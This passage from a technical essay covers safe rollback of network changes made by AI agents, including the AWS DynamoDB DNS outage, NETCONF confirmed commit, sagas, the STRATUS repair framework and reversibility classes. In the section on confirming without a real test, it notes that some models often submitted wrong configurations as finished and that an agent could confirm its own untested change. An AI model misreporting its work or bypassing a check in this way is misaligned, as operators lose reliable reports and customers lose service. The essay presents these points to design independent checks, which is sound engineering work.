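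An Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the previous one, then updated DynamoDB's names one at a time. On 19 October, one Enactor passed this check but then hit unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every name. When the second Enactor finished, it started to delete plans much older than its own. At the same time, the first Enactor reached the main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which left the name with no addresses and the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan.

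The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers had traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and manually restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers gradually regained their connections over the next 15 minutes as cached copies of the empty record expired.

A token that only identified the latest lock holder probably wouldn't have prevented this. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains an automatically generated transcript of a talk by Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer. According to the transcript, the Enactors already used an expiring lock for each name, stored as a DNS record. Every update first deleted and recreated this record, and the whole update failed if another Enactor had taken the lock. Howard said this mechanism was not the problem. A delayed Enactor could wait its turn, obtain the lock properly, and still write an old plan.

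A token that numbered the plans would have stopped the overwrite if the DNS service had compared the numbers in the same transaction as each update. The service would have rejected the older plan because the main name already had the newer one. Separately, a rule against deleting a plan in use would have kept DynamoDB reachable, though with an outdated list of addresses.

Two outside reconstructions reproduce the sequence, but neither tests a token. Younas (2025) modelled it with software that tries every possible order of events. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on his work and shows that the fault can occur when an Enactor receives a plan, applies it and cleans up in three separate steps, because another Enactor can act between them. Combining the three into one uninterrupted step removes the fault. AWS now plans to use such formal methods even for DynamoDB's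 DNS services, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

A small drawback of numbering the plans is that the check would also block a deliberate return to an older plan, so operators would have to reissue the old contents under a new number.

An agent can make the same mistake as the delayed Enactor if it reads a configuration, spends several minutes planning, and commits a change after an engineer has edited the same settings. Rereading the values just before the commit makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The draft should include the version number of the configuration it was based on, and the device should refuse the commit if that version has changed. RESTCONF, a protocol related to NETCONF that uses web requests, supports this kind of conditional edit.

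The AWS outage also shows that recovery can be slow when many leases expire together. The system that manages the company's physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to check in every few minutes. It could not do this without DynamoDB. Customers' running programs were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease. When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew so many leases that they timed out before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and did not restore the last leases until 5:28 a.m. An operator with many agents should renew their leases in small groups after a monitoring failure.

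Later that morning, AWS's automatic health checks mistakenly took working equipment out of service. AWS had put new servers into service before their network settings arrived, so the checks failed even on some healthy load balancers, the machines that distribute traffic. The results kept switching between healthy and unhealthy, which overloaded the checking system and caused it to remove more capacity. Engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and working capacity returned. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

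## Automatic rollback on a single device

A lapsed lease stops an agent from making more changes but leaves its last change in place. If that change cut the management link, the router itself has to undo it. *RFC 6241* (Enns, 2011), the NETCONF standard, defines confirmed commit for this purpose.

### Commit, test, confirm

The client, the program sending commands to the router, edits the candidate configuration and sends a commit marked "confirmed". The router applies the candidate configuration and starts a timer. The client then tests the new configuration and, if it works, sends an ordinary commit to make it permanent. If that second commit doesn't arrive in time, the router restores the earlier configuration. The deadline is 600 seconds unless the client sets a different one.

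A client that finds a problem early can send a cancel-commit command, and the router reverts immediately. The client can also send another confirmed commit, which restarts the timer and may add further changes.

The router also reverts if the session that made the change ends for any reason. This can restore service long before the deadline, but it would also undo a change that has to break the session, such as a new address for the management port. To prevent this, the client includes a "persist" token, preferably a random string. The change then stays in place when the session ends, and a client can confirm or cancel it from any session by supplying the same token.

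Confirmed commit works only on devices that have a candidate configuration. If the device keeps a separate startup copy, the client should save the change there only after confirming it. Otherwise, the startup copy will contain an untested change.

### Disputes over the wording

Suppose an agent makes one confirmed commit that changes a filter and another that changes a route, then confirms neither. The standard requires the router to return to its state "before the confirmed commit was issued", which could mean before the first commit or before the second. Jonathan Hansford proposed a correction, erratum 3821 in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), under which the router returns to its state before the first. He also wanted the text to explain that a "confirmed" commit is one that still needs confirmation, a usage taken from Juniper's Junos software. The IETF held the erratum for a future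 revision, so the published wording has not changed. An operator can avoid the ambiguity by allowing only one unconfirmed commit at a time.

In 2019 Hansford asked the IETF's NETCONF mailing list what undoes a change that has a persist token. One passage of the standard allowed only the timer or a cancel-commit to undo it, but another required the router to revert after any reboot, and an earlier erratum required it to revert whenever someone deliberately closed the session. Watsen (2019), in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, answered that only the timer or a cancel-commit should undo the change.

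The discussion then turned to reboots. Andy Bierman, one of the standard's editors, objected that if the client with the token disappears, even an administrator cannot cancel the change and can only wait or reboot the device. If the change survived reboots, waiting would be the only option. Watsen pointed out that some devices may have to reboot to apply any configuration, so they could never use confirmed commit if every reboot undid the change. The correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2019) lets manufacturers choose whether a device keeps waiting for confirmation of a change with a token after a reboot.

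Operators therefore need to test what their own routers do. They should also store each token where engineers can find it if the agent's host fails.

### How products differ

According to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, Junos uses the standard default deadline of 600 seconds and accepts deadlines from one second to about 136 years. A client can postpone the rollback indefinitely by repeating the confirmed commit, so an agent could keep an untested change in place for as long as the agent kept running. Junos does not offer confirmed commit for its ephemeral database, a separate store that programs use for frequent changes.

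Nokia's SR OS also has a 600-second default and supports tokens. Unlike the standard, it does not let the confirming commit add further changes. This is safer for agents because the confirmation cannot introduce an untested edit.

Confusing the units of a rollback deadline can cause serious mistakes. According to Nokia's *Configuration workflow commands*, the number after "commit confirmed" means seconds on Cisco's IOS XR unless the user specifies minutes. Junos counts in minutes, so an agent that enters 240 gets four minutes on IOS XR and four hours on Junos. Default deadlines can differ even within one product. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* gives 300 seconds for the OcNOS command line, while the company's NETCONF guide for OcNOS gives 600. An agent should always set the deadline explicitly, in the right unit.

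An optional extension to the gNMI protocol added a similar feature. The SR Linux router software supports it, according to Nokia's *gNMI*. OpenConfig's *gnmi_ext.proto* (2018) requires the client to give each commit an ID and to repeat it when confirming or cancelling. The device rejects a second commit of this kind while one is pending. A newer version, documented in pkg.go.dev's *gnmi ext*, also lets the client change the deadline of a pending commit.

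Operators cannot assume that their software uses confirmed commit. A Cisco driver for managing Nokia routers over gNMI leaves it off by default. According to YumaWorks' *how to use the confirmed commit procedure in restconf*, RESTCONF does not officially include it, though YumaWorks adds it to its own server.

An older method works on many devices without any of these features. An engineer schedules a restart for five minutes later, then edits the running configuration without saving it. If the change works, the engineer cancels the restart and saves. If the change cuts off the engineer, the router restarts with its old startup configuration. *Recovering from Network Automation Failures*, a blog post about scripted changes, recommends this only as a "bigger hammer" when confirmed commit is unavailable. The restart stops all traffic through the router and discards everyone's unsaved changes.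 On E1, a five-minute timer would use up all the tolerable time before the restart began.

| Mechanism | Default deadline | To confirm | To revert early |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETCONF standard | 600 s | Ordinary commit | Cancel-commit |
| Junos command line | 10 min | Commit | Load the previous version and commit |
| SR OS command line | 10 min | Accept command | Cancel command |
| gNMI extension | Client sends a duration | Confirm, with the commit's ID | Cancel, with the same ID |
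| Scheduled restart | None; engineer sets the time | Cancel the restart and save | Restart immediately |

### E1 with and without a confirmed commit

In the worse version of the E1 example, the agent's filter drops the management session as well as customers' packets. The table compares an ordinary commit with a confirmed commit that has a 220-second deadline.

| Seconds | Ordinary commit | Confirmed commit |
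|---|---|---|
| 0 | The filter stops customers' traffic and cuts off the agent | The same happens, and E1 starts its timer |
| 30 | An alarm sounds, but engineers cannot log in | The same |
| 60 | Routes have settled; E1 still drops traffic | A test of customers' traffic begins |
| 120 | Engineers look for another way in | The test has failed, so nothing confirms the change |
| 220 | The outage continues | The timer expires and E1 removes the filter |
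| 240 | Last chance to start moving traffic to E2 in time | Routes are settling again |
| 280 | The outage continues | Customers' traffic is back |
| 300 | The tolerable time ends | Service has been back for 20 seconds |

With the ordinary commit, the outage could last until someone reaches E1's power switch. If that takes 40 minutes, customers lose service for at least 2,400 seconds instead of 280.

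The standard requires E1 to revert when a session ends, but E1 does not revert as soon as the agent loses contact. The filter silently drops packets, so E1 receives no message that the connection has closed and may treat the session as open for many minutes. If E1 tested the session every 10 seconds and closed it after three failed tests, it would remove the filter after about 30 seconds, and customers would have service again after about 90 seconds.

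### Deriving the deadline

The deadline $D$ has to leave enough time to confirm a good change and still remove a bad one before the tolerable time $T$ ends:

$$t_{\text{converge}} + t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{respond}} < D < T - t_{\text{reconverge}}$$

The term $t_{\text{respond}}$ on the left is the time the agent needs to read the test results and send the confirmation. The term $t_{\text{reconverge}}$ on the right is the convergence time after the router reverts. For E1, the lower limit is 60 + 60 + 90 = 210 seconds and the upper limit is 300 − 60 = 240 seconds. A deadline of 220 seconds satisfies both limits, even if E1 takes another 10 seconds to restore the old configuration.

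The default of 600 seconds is too long. E1 would drop traffic for 600 seconds and then need 60 more to converge, so the outage would last about 660 seconds, more than twice the tolerable time.

For some routers, no deadline works. If E1 needed 80 seconds to converge, the deadline's lower limit would rise to 230 seconds and its upper limit would fall to 220. The operator would then have to shorten the test or the response, or move traffic to E2 before making the change.

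The agent's 90-second response is the easiest part to shorten. If separate software reads the test result and confirms within 5 seconds, the minimum deadline falls to 125 seconds. A 130-second deadline would then cap the outage from a bad change at 190 seconds.

This calculation assumes that E1 worked before the change. If the change was meant to repair an outage, reverting it brings the original fault back. The operator then needs another fallback, such as the pre-approved move to E2.

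### Confirming without a real test

The router accepts the confirmation without checking whether the change works. An early proposal included a "verified-commit procedure", but the working group leaned towards separating verification from the commit, according to a message titled *4741bis* (2009). Enns also leaves the choice of test outside the standard.

An agent can therefore send both commits in a row without testing anything. If its filter blocks customers but not the management link, the confirmation still arrives and the device keeps the faulty filter. This risk is realistic because some models in the tests by Liu and colleagues often submitted wrong configurations as finished.

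The remedy is to have separate software send the confirmation, as in the specification for E1 in the section on machinery standards. A gateway between the agent and E1 can make the confirmed commit on the agent's behalf, keep control of the session and any token, and confirm only after an independent probe reports success. Ordinary account permissions may not be enough to stop the agent from sending the confirmation itself, because the first commit and the confirmation are the same NETCONF command with different parameters, and an account allowed to send one can often send the other.

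The gateway should usually not use a persist token, so that E1 still reverts the change if its session with the gateway ends. The gateway needs a token only for changes that have to break that session.

A test can also pass because it uses a path that the change did not affect. Enns suggests a ping from the client's own system, a comparison of routing tables, or a check that a new neighbour has connected. If E1's filter blocked only customers' packets, the agent's ping would succeed. The routing table would also look normal, because the filter lets routing messages through. Juniper's *confirmed commit from platform* describes management software that automatically verifies the new configuration on the device. A successful check shows that the software can still reach the device, but customers may be cut off.

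The probe should instead send traffic from outside the region, using the kinds of traffic customers use, and the operator has to make sure it goes through E1. Otherwise it may arrive through E2 and hide the fault. The probe also needs about 60 randomly chosen source addresses to have a 95% chance of detecting a filter that blocks 5% of customers, by the $3/p$ rule from the section on machinery standards.

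The same test should pass just before the change, so that a failure afterwards is evidence that the change caused it. The probe itself can also break, which would make E1 revert good changes. A second probe in another network helps to distinguish a broken probe from a bad change.

### Slow convergence and late confirmations

If convergence takes 150 seconds instead of 60, E1's test finishes at 210 seconds and the agent responds at 300. But the timer expires at 220, so E1 removes a correct change and the routers have to converge again.

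Like the time budget, the formula therefore needs a slow-case convergence time. The gateway can also extend the deadline once, but only while the probe shows that customer traffic is getting through. The upper limit on the deadline matters only during an outage, so this extension does not prolong one.

A confirmation that arrives after the revert can cause the router to reapply the rejected change permanently. Over NETCONF, a confirmation without a token looks like any other commit, so if the rejected draft is still in the candidate configuration, the router may apply it with no timer running to undo it. The gateway should discard the draft after a revert and refuse late confirmations. With a token, the router can reject a late confirmation itself, because the token no longer matches a pending change.

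Engineers sometimes lose good changes because they forget to confirm them. On a mailing list for network operators, one complained that Junos beeps only after it has reverted the change. Owen replied that Junos saves both the unconfirmed change and the revert as full commits, so a user can reload the lost version. An agent can do the same, but it should apply the restored change as another confirmed commit with its own test.

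### Erasing someone else's change

The router restores a whole earlier configuration, which may remove more than the agent's change. Suppose that 100 seconds after the agent's commit, an engineer adds a new customer to E1. The timer expires at 220 seconds, and E1 returns to a configuration without that customer.

Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration before editing it and keeping the lock until the change is permanent or reverted. However, the router releases the lock when the session holding it ends, so a change with a persist token can remain pending with no lock to protect later edits. The gateway should block other changes to E1 during this time, or at least warn engineers that a revert may erase their work.

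Locking can also delay an urgent repair, because nobody else can edit E1 until the test ends. An engineer with sufficient rights can end the agent's session, which releases the lock and reverts the agent's change if that change has no token. If it has one, the engineer must use the token to cancel the change separately, which is another reason to keep tokens accessible.

If the agent and an engineer share a candidate configuration, the agent may commit the engineer's half-finished edits along with its own. An IETF draft proposes private candidates, so that each client commits only its own changes. The agent still needs the lock, because a later revert could erase changes that another client has committed.

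### What the old configuration does not restore

Rolling back a router's configuration restores its settings, but not the information the router has learned or built up since it started.

For example, if the agent's filter blocked BGP messages for 220 seconds, a neighbour with a 90-second hold timer would already have ended its session with E1 and discarded E1's routes. After the revert, the two routers have to reconnect and exchange all their routes, which may take longer than the usual 60 seconds.

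Customers' connections may not recover either. Many firewalls keep a table of open connections, and routers that share one public address among several customers record which customer each connection belongs to. If a change clears either table, existing calls and downloads break, and restoring the settings does not bring them back. Even if the tables survive, programs on customers' computers may have timed out. Routers also have to relearn any lost entries in the tables that match network addresses to the hardware addresses of nearby devices.

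When service returns, thousands of programs may reconnect at once and overload the router or the login system behind it. A scheduled restart makes this worse because it clears every table in the router's memory.

The operator can measure the full recovery time on a spare router by committing a bad filter, letting the timer expire, and recording when traffic and new connections work normally again. This longer time should replace the 60 seconds of convergence on the right-hand side of the formula. If full recovery takes 100 seconds, for example, the upper limit falls from 240 to 200 seconds, below E1's lower limit of 210. The operator would then need the faster confirmation by separate software.

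Some losses are avoidable. Paired firewalls can copy their connection tables to each other, and many routers support graceful restart, which lets neighbours briefly keep using existing routes while a routing session reconnects. The agent should also have only restricted access to commands that clear tables or close sessions. These commands act directly on live information, so a confirmed commit cannot reverse them.

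## Undoing a plan with many steps

A confirmed commit returns one router to its earlier configuration. Many plans change several routers, and if each one reverts independently, the network can end up with a combination of settings that nobody intended.

### A mixture of old and new settings

Suppose all traffic leaving the region goes out through E1, and E2 passes any outgoing packets to E1. The agent wants to free E1's outside connection for maintenance. It plans the opposite arrangement, in which E2 sends packets out directly and E1 passes its packets to E2. Both arrangements work, but only one of the two mixtures does:

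| E1's setting | E2's setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old: send out | Old: pass to E1 | All traffic leaves through E1 |
| Old: send out | New: send out | Each router uses its own exit |
| New: pass to E2 | New: send out | All traffic leaves through E2 |
| New: pass to E2 | Old: pass to E1 | Packets loop and never leave |

The routes in this example are fixed settings, so the routing protocol does not correct the loop.

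Automatic rollback can cause a routing loop. Suppose the agent changes router E2 first and router E1 100 seconds later. It gives each confirmed commit a 220-second deadline and intends to confirm both once the whole plan has passed its test. Then the management links fail before it can confirm either change. E2 reverts at 220 seconds and E1 at 320, so outgoing traffic loops for 100 seconds. Both routers worked as designed, but they reverted in the order the agent changed them, and a safe undo needs the reverse order.

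A longer deadline on E2 would correct the order, but E2's timer would have to run for more than 320 seconds. A bad change to E2 could then last longer than the tolerable time of 300 seconds.

### Network-wide transactions

A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. To run one across E1 and E2, software locks both configurations, loads a draft on each router and has each router validate its draft. If either router reports an error or doesn't respond, the software discards both drafts before they affect any traffic. Otherwise, it makes a confirmed commit on each router, tests the result and confirms both commits.

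The two routers still do not switch at the same instant, and a link can fail between the two confirmations. If E1 receives its confirmation and E2 does not, E2 reverts, the loop appears, and no timer is left to end it. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can rule out every such disagreement, but the order of confirmations determines which disagreement is possible. The software can confirm E2, wait for the reply, and then confirm E1. If E1's confirmation is lost, E1 reverts and each router uses its own exit.

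The transaction also has to cover the whole plan. AWS replaced the plan behind each name in a transaction, so two Enactors working at once could not leave a name with parts of both plans. But in the October 2025 outage, the clean-up step ran outside that transaction.

Undoing a plan that succeeded is a different task from abandoning one that failed. It may be necessary when a change passes every network test but breaks a customer's application that relied on undocumented behaviour. According to the blog post *Implementing 'Undo' Functionality in Network Automation*, Cisco's NSO software rolls back a multi-device transaction if it cannot reach a device or a device refuses the change, but it may not offer a true undo after the transaction succeeds.

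### Orders that keep every step safe

Routers change one at a time, so a plan can be safer if every mixture of old and new configurations works. Noyes, Warszawski and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Synthesis of Network Updates*, built a tool that searches for an order of changes that meets this condition. The operator states rules that must hold throughout, for example that no packet loops and that a filter always protects a certain server. In the E1 example, the tool would have to change E2 before E1.

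The search grows quickly with the number of routers. Ten routers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of old and new settings, and 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders in which to change them. The tool learns from counterexamples, so if changing E1 before E2 causes a loop, it can reject every order that does so without testing each one. Noyes and colleagues report that the tool handled networks of a thousand switches, tens of which changed.

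A stricter method makes every packet follow either the old configuration or the new one along its whole path. In this "two-phase update", software installs the new rules beside the old ones, then edge routers start labeling arriving packets for the new rules. The devices temporarily need room for both sets. *Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates* (2014) argues that such overheads can make the method impractical, and that many networks need only certain properties to hold during the change, which can often be achieved by making the updates in a suitable order.

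Some changes have no safe order. If routers E1 and E2 encrypt the link between them with a shared key, replacing the key on either one first breaks the link. The usual solution is to add a step in which both routers accept both keys.

A safe order also helps when the plan fails. If the agent crashes halfway, it leaves a mixture of old and new settings that the software has already checked. Undoing the steps in reverse goes through the same mixtures, so the undo is also safe if nothing else has changed. However, the check depends on the software's model of the network, and the software has to wait for the routers to settle between steps.

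### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way to undo long jobs in databases. A transaction that runs for hours normally locks the records it uses and makes other work wait. A saga splits the job into smaller transactions, $T_1$ to $T_n$, and commits each one before starting the next. Each step has a compensating step $C_i$, which offsets its effect. The system guarantees that one of these two sequences runs:

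$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1$$

where $j$ is the number of steps that finished before the job failed.

For the edge routers, $T_1$ makes E2 send packets out directly and $T_2$ makes E1 pass its packets to E2. The software confirms $T_1$ before it starts $T_2$, so E2 has no timer that could expire too early. If $T_2$ fails, E1's timer can undo it. The software then runs $C_1$ to return E2 to its old setting.

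Compensation does not necessarily restore the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a seat by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. It cannot restore the old number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since. Similarly, if an agent added a rule to a shared filter, the compensating step should remove only that rule and keep any that engineers added later. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a range of such steps, from ordinary undo to steps written for a single application.

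The drawback is that others can see and use a saga's partial results. If a second agent notices that E2 has started to carry outgoing traffic, it might move other traffic away from E2 just before the first agent reverses the change.

The system must also store the compensating steps where they will survive a crash. In one version of the design, it saves the code for each compensating step in the database before the original step commits. An agent's gateway should do the same, because the agent cannot work out the undo after a crash.

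A compensating step can also fail, for example because of a programming error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative version or having a programmer repair the step by hand. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, since the unfinished saga holds no locks and other work can continue. In a network, the partly undone configuration keeps directing traffic during the repair, so the operator also needs an order for undoing the steps that keeps the network safe after each one.

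Sometimes it is better to continue than to undo the completed steps. A saga can save its progress at chosen points and restart from the latest one. If a brief link fault interrupts the change to E1, the software can retry that step without undoing the change to E2.

### The no-regression rule in STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied transactions to language-model agents that repair cloud applications. The applications ran on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across many computers, so the tests did not involve router configurations.

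STRATUS has four agents. The first detects the failure, the second diagnoses it, the third carries out a repair and the fourth undoes the repair if it fails. Fixed program logic, not a language model, decides which agent runs next. The first two agents can only read the system's state.

STRATUS judges a repair by a severity score. For a state $s$,

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service commitments and $|L|$ the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive numbers. A complete outage has infinite severity.

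Each repair follows three rules:

1. **Checkpoint.** The repair agent records the present state, $s_{\text{pre}}$.
2. **Execute.** It runs its commands one after another, which leads to a new state, $s_{\text{post}}$.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the system has not crashed and $\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}})$, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent restores $s_{\text{pre}}$.

The method assumes that only one agent may write at a time, that the undo restores the checkpoint exactly, and that a transaction contains at most $K$ commands.

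Chen and colleagues use these rules to prove by induction that the severity outside a transaction never exceeds its value $b$ when STRATUS first detects the failure. The claim holds at the start, when the severity equals $b$. Suppose it holds at some later point. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same. If a transaction commits, the third rule ensures that the severity is no higher than before. If it aborts, the undo restores a state whose severity was already at most $b$. The claim therefore holds after every next step.

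In one STRATUS example, an agent stops a service, installs a faulty version of its program and starts three copies. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because the final severity is higher than the original, STRATUS aborts the repair and restores the original state. In another example, a correct upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. A rule against any temporary worsening would have blocked that repair.

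The induction does not depend on the limit $K$ and works for transactions of any length. $K$ limits how long the repair agent holds the exclusive right to write. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 after testing total limits of 3 to 30 steps per problem. With GPT-4o, the success rate across all types of task rose from 0% at three steps to about 54% at ten and improved little beyond 15.

STRATUS keeps a stack of changes and undoes them starting with the latest. If an action can't be undone, STRATUS rejects it or replaces it with a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. The undo agent works through the stack mechanically, so an abort does not depend on a language model's judgement.

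### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, all old models by 2026. They used 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab and 18 from another, ITBench. With GPT-4o, the success rates were:

| System | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
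| Benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it, because failed repairs that weren't undone left the system harder to fix. With only one attempt, it solved two, fewer than the benchmark's own agent. Its lead therefore came from being able to retry safely, not from better first plans.

Undo made no difference to the success rate on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected programs cleared the alerts because the benchmark's artificial fault did not return. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work with real faults, such as a wrong configuration or broken hardware.

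The weaker models solved fewer problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 23.1% on AIOpsLab and 19.4% on ITBench, while Llama 3.3 solved 23.1% and 28.0%. The result for GPT-4o also depended on temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. GPT-4o solved 69.2% at a temperature of zero, but only 33.3% to 56.4% at the four higher settings tested. These figures are uncertain because there were only 13 problems, so each one changes the rate by almost eight percentage points.

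STRATUS was also slow. It averaged 1,721 seconds per problem on ITBench and 812 on AIOpsLab, where the benchmark's own agent averaged 223. If E1 had stopped carrying traffic, even the 812-second average would have exceeded the tolerable time by more than eight minutes.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee does not limit how bad conditions become during a transaction. Chen and colleagues call these intermediate states "hidden" because the other agents don't see them, but customers still experience them. Even a complete outage satisfies the guarantee if the undo then restores the earlier state. In the tests, STRATUS retried after a failed attempt at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab repair problems and at least five times in more than 30%. If five failed attempts each stopped E1's traffic for 60 seconds, they would use up the 300 seconds of tolerable time, even though the severity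 after each attempt would be no worse than at the start.

The limit of 20 commands does not solve this, because it does not limit how long they take. If each command needed 60 seconds of convergence, a full transaction would last 20 minutes. An operator can add a time limit and abort as soon as the severity passes a chosen ceiling. A ceiling of 20 would have stopped the faulty upgrade at 24, but it would also have stopped the correct one at 22.

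The severity score can also fall when a repair causes damage. If all three weights are 1, a repair that clears five minor alerts but causes one serious alert and one broken service commitment lowers the score by three, so STRATUS keeps it. A filter that blocks monitoring data may also lower the score by making alerts disappear. Software should therefore count missing data as a failure, not as an absence of alerts.

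One AIOpsLab problem shows why a score needs several sources. A service was running the wrong program file, yet every component appeared healthy. When STRATUS sent test requests, 115 out of 117 failed. STRATUS combines alerts, test requests and component health to decide whether it has finished. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that side effects may still go unnoticed if they do not immediately raise an alert. STRATUS removes such effects when it aborts a repair, but they remain if the repair commits.

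Exact undo is often unavailable too. Chen and colleagues say that perfect undo remains difficult when an application has internal state or has already affected an outside system, and that some actions need more complex compensation. They also acknowledge that their rules may not block every destructive command. In a network, the undo command must also reach the router, so a change that could cut the management link still needs a confirmed commit.

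Chen and colleagues argue that their rule still makes automation much less risky, because the operator can check small stages instead of trusting a whole plan. That seems right for changes with quick, measurable effects and a reliable undo. The argument is less convincing for a change whose damage appears only when evening traffic arrives or a backup link fails, because the transaction has already committed by then.

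### When others change the network too

STRATUS uses a lock to let only one of its own agents write at a time. The lock does not stop an engineer or an unrelated program from changing the same system, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of support for concurrent writers as a limitation.

The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent acts. Suppose the severity is 15, and a repair raises it by 3 while an unrelated fault clears and lowers it by 5. The total falls to 13, so STRATUS keeps the harmful repair. Similarly, a new fault elsewhere could make STRATUS undo a good repair.

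People repairing a network can also undo each other's work. In *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022*, Strickx and Hartman (2022) describe a routing change that disconnected 19 data centres. These made up 4% of the company's network, but the outage affected half of all requests. The change moved two rules below another that rejected everything, so routers stopped announcing addresses that the servers and engineers needed. Engineers found the cause at 06:58 but did not finish reversing the change until 07:42, partly because they overwrote each other's work and reverted earlier reverts, which made the fault reappear from time to time. Strickx and Hartman mention no AI agents, but several agents repairing the same fault could make the same mistake much faster.

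*Implementing 'Undo' Functionality in Network Automation* recommends treating each undo as a new transaction, with checks that protect any later changes. Software can apply this rule to each setting. If the agent changed a value from 100 to 200, the software restores 100 only if the value is still 200. If an engineer has since set it to 150, the software blocks the undo and prompts a person to decide.

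This check misses changes that depend on each other. Suppose the agent opens a path through E2 and an engineer then connects a new customer who needs that path. The agent's setting still has the value it wrote, so the check passes, but undoing the agent's change would disconnect the customer.

### Later systems for agents

Some newer systems try to track which steps in a plan depend on which. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) logs every action and builds a graph of these dependencies. When a step fails, SAFEFLOW notifies the steps that depend on it, which can then be rolled back or replanned. A shared lock prevents agents from changing the same resource at the same time. The lock would protect a network only if engineers and older scripts used it too.

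*DART* (2026) addresses how to recover from a failed step when later steps have already committed. Before rolling back the failed part, it checks whether the later work can remain valid. In tests, it recovered better than simpler local rollback when later commitments mattered, and none of the rollbacks it allowed were unsafe. It also repeated less work than restarting the whole task.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every tool records with its changes. If the task fails, software can find all of its changes, restore saved versions where they exist and run compensating steps for the rest, without undoing another agent's work. The paper leaves open when software should roll back and when it should let the agent repair a partial result.

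For E1 and E2, an operator could base that decision on the mixtures checked before the plan began. If each router is using its own exit, traffic still flows, so the agent can take time to repair the failed step. If packets are looping, separate software should restore E1's old setting immediately, without waiting for the agent's diagnosis.

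## Changes that cannot be undone

Restoring E1's old setting ends a packet loop because the operator still has the old setting and can still send it to E1, and because nobody outside the network has acted on the new one. Many changes to a live network fail at least one of these conditions. A rollback cannot fully repair the damage from those changes, so the safeguard has to act before the commit.

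### Conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, preprint, November 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a system exactly. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, in a version history or a copy made before the change. The actor must be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

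Without a confirmed commit, the agent's bad filter on E1 does not meet the second condition, because it cuts the link the agent needs to restore the old configuration. The third condition is harder to meet, because restoring a backup cannot change what other people already know or have done.

An undo command does not prove that these conditions hold. In one test on a small database, Waghmare and Sufi found that a tool saved each update permanently before it returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to reverse. In another, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so comparing the two would not have revealed the loss. A check has to confirm both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

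### Five reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi grade the actions of AI agents on a scale from R0 to R4:

| Class | Meaning | Default rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Meets all three conditions | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
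| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

R3 also covers changes to access, credentials, physical state and availability (whether a service is up). An action takes the class of its most serious effect, and an unknown action counts as R4.

A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that it may not be harmless, because it can call functions with other effects. A tool that can run any command on a router is even harder to classify. Unless software can reliably recognise the harmless commands, the tool has to take the class of the most harmful one, and a person would have to approve every use. Separate tools for reading counters, editing filters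 and announcing routes avoid this.

An operator needs to grade a change's severity separately from its reversibility. Deleting an old log file is irreversible but may harm nobody, while a filter that stops a city's network traffic for four minutes is serious even if the router can remove the filter.

### Two other schemes

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. It uses "idempotent" for actions that only read. Network engineers normally use the word for a change that has the same result when repeated, such as setting the same address twice, so the label could lead them to treat a write as harmless.

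Zhai and colleagues study what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, that action has to be compensated for. If the action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, and a better model cannot change them. It could, however, avoid taking the wrong action in the first place, a possibility the proof does not consider. The remedy is to give the agent tools with an undo function, or to put irreversible steps last.

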